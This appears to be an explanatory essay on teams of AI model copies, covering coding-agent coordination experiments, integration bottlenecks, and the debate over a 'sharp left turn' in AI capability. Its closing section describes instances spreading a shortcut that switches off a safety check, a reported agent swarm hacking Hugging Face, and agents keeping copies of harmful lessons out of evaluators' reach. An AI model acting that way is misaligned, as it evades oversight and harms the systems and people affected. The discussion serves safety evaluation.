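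Each author can now appear on at most five submissions, and papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and holds them responsible for the submission, including any substantial use of AI, which they must disclose. Authors must also submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

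Like the rules for a shared memory, some of these rules attach a source to each contribution and limit how much any one author can add. The video, by contrast, tests whether a person understands the result, not whether the result is right. An author could presumably learn to explain an AI's proof with the AI's help, but that would still serve the committee's purpose if the author really learned it.

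The limit of five papers probably had only a modest effect on the total, since it doesn't stop a large number of people from each sending in one or two. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list has 1,665. Under these rules, the conference could reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its authors explained it badly. The proof would still be public, so other people and AI systems could check it and build on it.

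## What does it cost to fit many copies' work together?

Contributions that each pass their checks may still not work together. Integration cost is the work needed to fit separate contributions into one functioning whole.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents start from the same program, which looks up prices in a database. The first agent makes the program faster by having it save each price it looks up, and changes the function that updates a price to also delete the saved price. The second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each version works, and Git, the standard software for combining changes, finds no conflict between them. But when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the combined program still shows the saved price of 100, because the new function doesn't delete it.

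Two copies of one model could still write code that doesn't work together. Suppose one copy changes a program so that it saves prices, and the other writes code that updates the real prices but doesn't delete the saved ones. Both copies would know from training that a program has to delete saved prices when the real ones change. But the second copy also needs to know that this program now saves prices, and that fact is only in the first copy's context. Their identical weights don't contain it, though they may sometimes lead both copies to the same choice.

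Xia and colleagues also tested this on Django, a widely used web framework. A script changed how other code had to use one of Django's functions, while an agent that hadn't seen the change wrote code that relied on that function. The combined code failed in 97 percent of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the finished change, 82 percent of runs succeeded. But with pairs of tasks from Django's real history, combining the code caused a new failure in only one of 834 runs. Django's developers had reviewed those changes and may have already made them compatible, so these results don't show how often such clashes happen in everyday work.

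### Two agents on one program

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests for changes to the same program. Some pairs of requests clashed. For example, one request might be to ignore capitalization when sorting a list, and the other to add an option to sort in reverse. Both changes involve rewriting the same line, although one line could do both jobs. In other pairs, the two pieces of code had to use each other, so the agents needed to choose matching names and data formats.

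Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the combined program passed the tests for both requests, and token use relative to one agent doing both jobs.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Cost | Connected requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 1.00 | 86 | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 1.17 | 57 | 1.14 |
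| Two at once, able to send messages | 20 | 1.42 | 63 | 1.43 |
| The same, but each also sees the other's request | 56 | 2.74 | 83 | 1.31 |
| Two in turn, the second starting from the first's code | 54 | 1.18 | 77 | 1.12 |

Six combinations of other models and agent software showed the same pattern. When parallel agents failed on clashing requests, both agents' code had usually passed its own tests. On connected requests, about half the failures came from code that merged without conflict but used different names or data formats, so even copies of one model often made different choices.

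In 88 percent of conversations about clashing requests, the agents discussed the code in dispute. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before they started editing. Taking turns recovers most of the lost performance, but gives up the time that working in parallel was meant to save.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark of 652 tasks, found a similar problem with older models. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Messaging each other helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

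In a smaller test with 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of this decline is expected because each extra agent normally adds another feature that has to work. If features failed independently at the two-agent rate, success would be 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four. The rest probably comes from the difficulty of coordinating more agents.

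### Teams of 16 to 1,024

A team of 16 agents contains 120 pairs whose work could clash, and a team of 1,024 contains 523,776. Most pairs have nothing to coordinate if the work splits into independent parts, so the amount of coordination needed depends heavily on how the work is divided.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file, worked on its own copy of the code, then merged its changes with the other agents'. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could work on a different one.

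Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This was effectively one giant task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got around this by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent hit different bugs in the remaining files. He writes that the agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, which will tend to be the same one for identical copies in the same situation.

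Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel, with help from the existing compiler for one part. According to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

Hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes coding software, spent about a week writing a web browser. In an early version of the system, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), agents claimed tasks in a shared file that only one of them could edit at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, and they avoided difficult tasks. The system worked much better when some agents planned and assigned tasks and others carried them out.

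Cursor also tried having one agent check and merge the other agents' work, but that agent quickly became a bottleneck, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Requiring every change to be free of errors created another bottleneck, because a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. After Cursor dropped both rules and accepted a small, steady number of errors, the system reached about 1,000 changes an hour. This postpones some of the integration work, since an agent still has to clean up the code before a release. In a later run, the agents split the browser into many self-contained parts. They then spent far less time waiting for code to compile, and the system ran several times faster.

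These cases suggest that dividing the work well matters more than warning agents about conflicts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested both approaches in scripted scenarios with 2 to 32 agents rewriting one file at the same time. Without coordination, the number of conflicts was always one less than the number of agents. Automatic warnings didn't reduce conflicts because they arrived after the edits. A planner that scheduled the work in advance prevented every conflict.

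The largest of these teams had no central planner. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours. They claimed their own tasks, reviewed one another's work and shared what they found. On five very difficult programs, a single agent's code passed an average of 19.3 percent of the tests. This rose to 20.7 percent with 8 agents, 26.5 percent with 32 and 28.8 percent with 128.

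Zhan and colleagues used up to 1,024 agents for one of these programs, the document converter pandoc. The pass rate was 33.9 percent with one agent, 50.9 percent with 128 and 55.1 percent with 1,024. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. In the largest team, some agents worked as integrators, merging and testing other agents' code, although the researchers hadn't assigned them this role.

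### The cost of running copies

The agents in this experiment all had the same six hours, but 1,024 agents can use up to 1,024 times as much computing power as one. Running copies of a model costs much more than making them. A company needs at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. Many instances can share those chips, but each instance needs roughly 100 billion arithmetic operations per token, because it does one multiplication and one addition for each of about 50 billion weights.

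Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000 over two weeks, or about $90 a day for each agent. At that rate, a thousand agents would cost $90,000 a day. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Each new session started with an empty context, and the agent spent significant time finding its way around the project.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares a single agent with one that could hand parts of the job to copies of itself. Both had to build whole programs. In NL2Repo they worked from a written specification, and in ProgramBench they had a working version to compare against. The table shows the percentage of hidden tests their programs passed on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

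| Model and benchmark | Single agent | With helpers | Cost compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |

At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. More than half of the gain in the last row came from a single task.

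The two benchmarks also show how integration can delay a team. NL2Repo tests each part of a program separately, and after five minutes the team had passed 47 percent of the tests, compared with 17 percent for the single agent. On ProgramBench, which tests the program as a whole, the team had no early lead. It had to wait for the file that connects the parts, which the main agent wrote later than the single agent did.

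On hard ProgramBench tasks, the average gain from helpers was larger, but it shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues got 6.7 of those 8.8 points by telling a single agent to study the original program first, which raised its cost by only half. Teams may still be worth their cost on very long jobs. When a team and a single agent both had to keep working for hours on three hard tasks, the team did clearly better at equal cost on one, slightly better on another and worse on the third.

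*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and teams with equal computing budgets on six kinds of work. At best, a team scored 81 percent higher than a single agent, on financial analysis that agents could divide up. At worst, a team scored 70 percent lower, on a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones. Adding agents generally hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. A team has to use some of its fixed token budget to coordinate, which leaves less for the work.

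### Evidence from software firms

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer completed. Ten months later, the average developer was submitting 44 a month instead of 21, and about 90 percent of the company's pull requests were labeled as written by AI. Part of the increase came from company-wide trends. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised the number of pull requests by 46 percent.

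The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, so the extra code doesn't seem to have caused many clashes serious enough for developers to remove it. But developers can also fix a clash later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those bugs were in new AI-written code. AI raised output by 44 percent in newer parts of the company's software but by only about 12 percent in older ones. Changes may be harder to fit into old code, although the newer parts also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

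Reviewers' workload doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from 19 percent. In nine months, the company's monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work from coding to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They measured coding activity in commits, which are sets of changes a developer saves to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised activity by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180 percent. But developers started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases,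 according to MIT Sloan.

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, so each release involves about 2.2 times as many commits as before. Releases may have become larger, or some of the extra commits may not have led to anything useful. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage, which somewhat supports the second explanation. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Integration is probably one of them, but their figures don't separate it from review, testing or deciding what to build.

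### When one step stays slow

A step that doesn't get faster limits the whole process. Let *f* be the share of the original time that this step takes, and suppose everything else becomes *s* times faster. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

If 30 percent of a project's time goes into a step that cannot be sped up, making the rest 100 times faster makes the whole project only about 3.3 times faster (1 / 0.307). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

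| Share of time in the slow step | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The limit may be even tighter in software. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard economic formula with this elasticity, and with the assumption that both are equally important to begin with, gives output as (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3). If human effort stays the same, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26 percent. The elasticity describes how developers worked with the tools they had at the time.

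AI can also shorten the slow step. In the 30 percent example, that step takes almost 98 percent of the remaining time once everything else is 100 times faster. Halving it then nearly doubles the overall speed-up, from 3.3 to 6.4 times. Before the acceleration, halving it would have made the project only 1.2 times faster. Companies therefore have more and more reason to automate whichever step is still slow.

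They have begun to do this with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. But 89 percent also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which is a new task. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average review took about 12 percent longer once a developer started using AI, perhaps because pull requests became larger. The company avoided a standstill partly by leaving more of the review to AI, which helps only if AI reviewers catch the problems that people would have caught.

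Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Cells take time to grow, and a trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, however many copies of an AI system work on it. Suppose a laboratory needs ten experiments in a row, and each takes two weeks to run and one week to plan and analyse. If AI does the planning and analysis instantly, the project takes 20 weeks instead of 30. If it also chooses experiments so well that the laboratory needs only five, the project takes ten weeks. Copies can run experiments side by side if they have enough equipment, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

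## Would exact copying cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

Checking, integration and slow experiments all limit a group of copies, but some researchers still expect AI to become far more capable than people within a few years, or even months. They usually cite our own species as a precedent. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

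In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares described a similar jump in AI, known as the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to start extending far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, reviews the resulting dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Much of the dispute is about why human abilities grew so quickly, and whether sharing knowledge could have the same effect on AI.

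### A company made up of copies

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that people think too much about how smart a single AI will be and too little about what a whole company of them could do. Patel developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can, and then argues roughly as follows:

- **Copying:** A company with one AI as good as its best engineer can run as many copies as its chips allow, all with the same skill and judgement. It can copy whole teams that work well together, too.
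- **Merging:** A central AI can send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learn. It would know far more about the company than any human chief executive could.
- **Population:** Larger and better-connected populations come up with more improvements, as Henrich has argued about human societies. AI companies could have orders of magnitude more members than today's largest firms.
- **Selection:** Successful human companies can't clone themselves, because they consist of people. AI companies could, so the best ones would multiply.

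Patel concludes that such companies would grow and improve at unprecedented speed, even if no single AI in them were smarter than a person. But Patel gives only a 25 percent chance that they will work roughly this way.

Copying is the best supported of these steps, although Patel's claim that an extra copy costs pennies can't include the cost of running it for long. Merging, as Patel imagines it, depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Copies would exchange internal representations with almost no misunderstanding, and precise edits would add a single insight to a model's weights. Today's methods for sharing activations and merging weights fall far short of that. The population argument is also weaker for copies than for people, because a million copies of one engineer will often have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

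Another limit Patel mentions is that a company's internal plans need some outside measure of success, which in a market economy is profit and loss. This feedback is slow, and a company that grows too large can lose touch with it.

None of this implies that the change would be sudden. Developers have always been able to copy a network's weights exactly, so something else would have to change to cause a jump. For example, the model might become good enough to be worth copying for a new kind of work. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and runs 100,000 instances of its best model. The table shows how much research they do together as the model improves, if their contributions simply add up.

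| Value of one instance, compared with one researcher | Value of all instances, in researchers | Total research, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2 times |
| 10% | 10,000 | 11 times |
| 100% | 100,000 | 101 times |

The model gets ten times better from each row to the next, but the total barely changes until the later rows, where it changes greatly. Byrnes similarly said in a 2026 interview that anyone who can build one human-level AI can run a million cooperating copies, and that the result would be superintelligent without any self-improvement. The lower rows of the table are too optimistic, though, because copies duplicate one another's work and still have to wait for experiments and checks.

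### Why culture may have made humans take off

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump in capability had a specific cause that doesn't apply to AI. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it has learned disappears when it dies. It passes on mainly its genes, which change only slightly from one generation to the next. According to Pope, humans used culture to pass on part of what they had learned, so the next generation could start from there. Progress could then speed up enormously without a sudden improvement in individual brains, because brains had always learned a vast amount that was lost when their owners died.

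Pope gives a rough estimate of the difference:

1. A brain makes at least two small adjustments, or updates, per second. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion.
2. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of their culture. That is still the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation.
3. Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

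These inputs are guesses. The estimate also treats one update to one brain as equal to one round of selection across a whole species, although Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. But on these assumptions, culture would be faster than genes unless people passed on less than about a billionth of what they learned, so the conclusion leaves a lot of room for error.

Pope argues that AI training has no waste on this scale. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the weights, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result, and then making one small change to the design.

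Developers train many new models largely from scratch, which may waste earlier work in the same way, but Pope argues that the loss is small because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If the factor is four, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Reusing all that work perfectly would therefore add a third to the newest model's training, rather than multiply it by a billion.

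Researchers have tried training methods with one learning process inside another, which is closer to how evolution produced brains. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner process than in the outer one. A later study removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. So developers who tried to recreate the conditions for a human-style jump would probably find it an inefficient way to build AI.

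### How well do we understand the human case?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of evolution. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers' hormones affect their offspring, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another animal perform it, which Kulveit thinks could support a great deal of imitation. He argues that if passing on more of what a brain has learned were easy and useful, it would be odd that animals hadn't evolved to do it long ago.

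Pope replied that these channels are saturated, so they give each generation the same head start. In the growth equation, knowledge in a species with saturated channels has levelled off, while humans crossed the threshold beyond which it keeps growing. Kulveit doubts that the channels are saturated, and suspects that animals don't pass on more because the benefits wouldn't outweigh the drawbacks.

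Kulveit suggests that humans may have found something more like new software than a bigger channel. Modems let the same old telephone line carry far more data, and symbolic language could have done something similar for brains. If so, a better way for AI systems to encode what they know might also bring a sudden improvement, even without an increase in the amount they can send. Existing methods for sharing activations haven't had this effect, but a better method could.

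Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argues that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily for millions of years, people would surely have taken that as evidence for steady progress in AI, so the jump that did happen must be at least some evidence against it.

Pope replied that the human jump is evidence for a general tendency to jump only if the human jump would have been less likely without that tendency. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that learning systems have this tendency, and that the tendency would have made the human jump certain. The table shows how likely they should think the tendency is after learning about the human case.

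| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | New belief in a general tendency |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope's position is close to the last row, because in his view wasted learning would explain the jump by itself. Kulveit's doubts are a reason to choose a lower number in the first column. But wasted learning is at least a plausible explanation, so a number near 1 percent is hard to defend. The human case therefore seems to be weak evidence for a jump in AI, as Mowshowitz says, but Soares's argument depends on it being strong evidence.

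Byrnes objects for a different reason. He thinks Pope explains how ideas spread but not how people judge them or keep building on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes thinks AI that could share ideas, judge them and keep building on the good ones might go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

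When Byrnes wrote the review, public models couldn't do this to any significant degree. A scientist who finds a mistake stops believing it, and the next textbook leaves it out, but a model could correct one only within its context window or during training. Byrnes noted that proof checkers could provide the missing judgement in mathematics, though he knew of no long-standing conjecture that AI had proved by itself. AI has since proved several. His argument now applies mainly to fields like law, military strategy and business, where no program can check whether an idea is right.

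### The experience that instances throw away

Kulveit also thinks today's AI is obviously wasteful. If you explain something new to a chatbot, the explanation doesn't carry over when you open a new chat. This looks a lot like Pope's account of animals before culture.

To estimate the size of this waste, suppose a company runs a million instances, each reading and writing a total of 100 tokens a second. Together they would process about 60 trillion tokens in a week. Developers of large open models reported training on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens in 2024 and 2025, so a week of work could exceed an entire training set. Over a year, the instances would process about 80 to 200 times as much text as one of those training sets.

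That is a lot, but far less than the factor of a billion in Pope's account. Much of the text would also be repetitive, private or written by the model itself, but some would be more useful than ordinary web pages because it records what an agent tried and whether it worked. Deployed instances do seem to discard the kind of resource Pope says is missing, but much less of it. Developers can already recover some of it through shared memories and training on logs, so they are more likely to tap it gradually than all at once. A breakthrough in continual learning could speed this up.

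Byrnes doubts that language models could build on their own discoveries without limit. In the 2026 interview, he imagined sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and the modern economy. He doesn't think the models would do the same, because their new ideas would exist only in their context windows.

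A reader replied that no human lives for thousands of years either. Each generation learns what it can and teaches the next. AI companies could do the same by giving a million instances of one model a week of experience each and training the next model on the results a month later.

Byrnes expected this to go wrong eventually, because the models would make mistakes, training would store those mistakes in the weights, and the next models would confidently build on them. Repeated training can make a model almost certain of an answer without teaching it anything about whether that answer is right. Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent of the time. Developers often make a model choose its words a little less randomly than its own probabilities imply. With one such setting (a "temperature" of 0.5), it would answer A 69 percent of the time.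 If they train the next model on those answers and repeat the process twice more, the figure rises to 84 percent and then 96 percent.

Another reader pointed out that the results could be quite different if the agents did real intellectual work, ran experiments and consulted people. In the example, one reliable test of A and B would be more useful than any number of repeated answers. Byrnes's sealed box leaves out contact with the outside world, which is the main thing deployed instances can contribute. But most of their experience doesn't come with a reliable test, so his worry still applies to a large part of it.

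### Two other routes to fast progress

Pope doesn't claim that AI progress will stay slow. He describes two ways it could speed up sharply:

- **AI research by AI:** AI systems help to improve AI, and progress accelerates around the time they contribute more than people do.
- **Data gathering by AI:** AI systems seek out data that would make them more capable. An AI that wants to get better at bioengineering, for example, might run and analyse biological experiments much faster than human scientists can.

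Pope expects either route to cause a smaller jump in capability than culture caused in humans, since neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble human culture, in which people work out how to teach one another and create material to learn from. He also asks why many copies of a human-level AI researcher, working at computer speed, wouldn't make research orders of magnitude faster.

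Byrnes thinks Pope puts too much weight on gathering data. Some scientists get far more out of each measurement than others, because they have better ideas about what to measure and what the results mean. A group of AI systems might even make discoveries from published papers whose data were analysed poorly. If that is right, slow experiments limit progress less than one would expect from the number of experiments.

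### The forecasts of November 2026

Recent forecasts of a jump rely mostly on AI doing AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

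AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the 10 percent of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents over the summer from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. These amounts don't measure how much the researchers achieved with the agents.

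The other reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 it struggled with high school competitions, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. Many advances in AI also come from combining existing ideas. Sholto Douglas thinks researchers could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

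A weak point in this argument is that testing a training method takes much more time and computing power than checking a proof. In Epoch AI's research test, two models fell far short of a method people had already invented. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also acknowledges that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

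Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, over the next three years, better AI will keep improving AI research with roughly the same chips and data, and so produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, thinks the chance is above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

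Ten years of progress in six months would be a 20-fold acceleration, while METR found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. That twofold increase can't settle the disagreement between the two sides, which is about how much the feedback will speed up progress once AI does most of the research.

Erdil also helped develop Patel's 2025 essay about automated companies, so someone can take the advantages of copying seriously and still expect slower change. None of these forecasts depends mainly on copying, although copying would multiply whatever a single AI researcher could do.

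Even cautious forecasts leave a substantial chance of very fast change. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down.

### Risks that tests of one model can miss

Safety evaluators usually test a model before release, when it hasn't yet learned anything from its work. A population of instances that share what they learn might later be able to do things the tested model couldn't. For example, He, Cai and colleagues trained a group of agents that pooled facts, and an evaluator who tested only one of those agents would have badly underestimated the group.

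Large populations also find rare things quickly. Suppose a harmful shortcut, such as a way to switch off a safety check, turns up once in 100,000 jobs. A test with 1,000 jobs has a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A thousand instances that each do 20 jobs a day would find it in about five days on average. If the instance that finds it saves it as a useful tip, every other instance can use it the same day.

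This could happen without any agent intending harm, since the shortcut only has to look like a good way to finish a job. Pillay (2026) reports in *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* that a "swarm" of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and that researchers now face the risk of AI systems developing their own cultures.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* discusses a story by Byrnes in which an intelligent designer sets up the first humans, then leaves them unsupervised for 100,000 years. On this view, the danger comes from learning for a long time without close feedback, whether or not generations replace one another. The same problem would arise on a smaller scale if thousands of agents added to a shared memory every day and nobody read it.

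Pope is more optimistic because developers can already experiment with AI research and data gathering on current systems and fix problems as they appear. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes what developers learn will still hold when the systems are much more capable. Evaluators can partly address this problem by testing a model together with the memory its instances will use, and repeating the tests as that memory grows. If they find a harmful lesson in the shared memory, they can delete it for every agent at once, provided no agent has saved a copy elsewhere.
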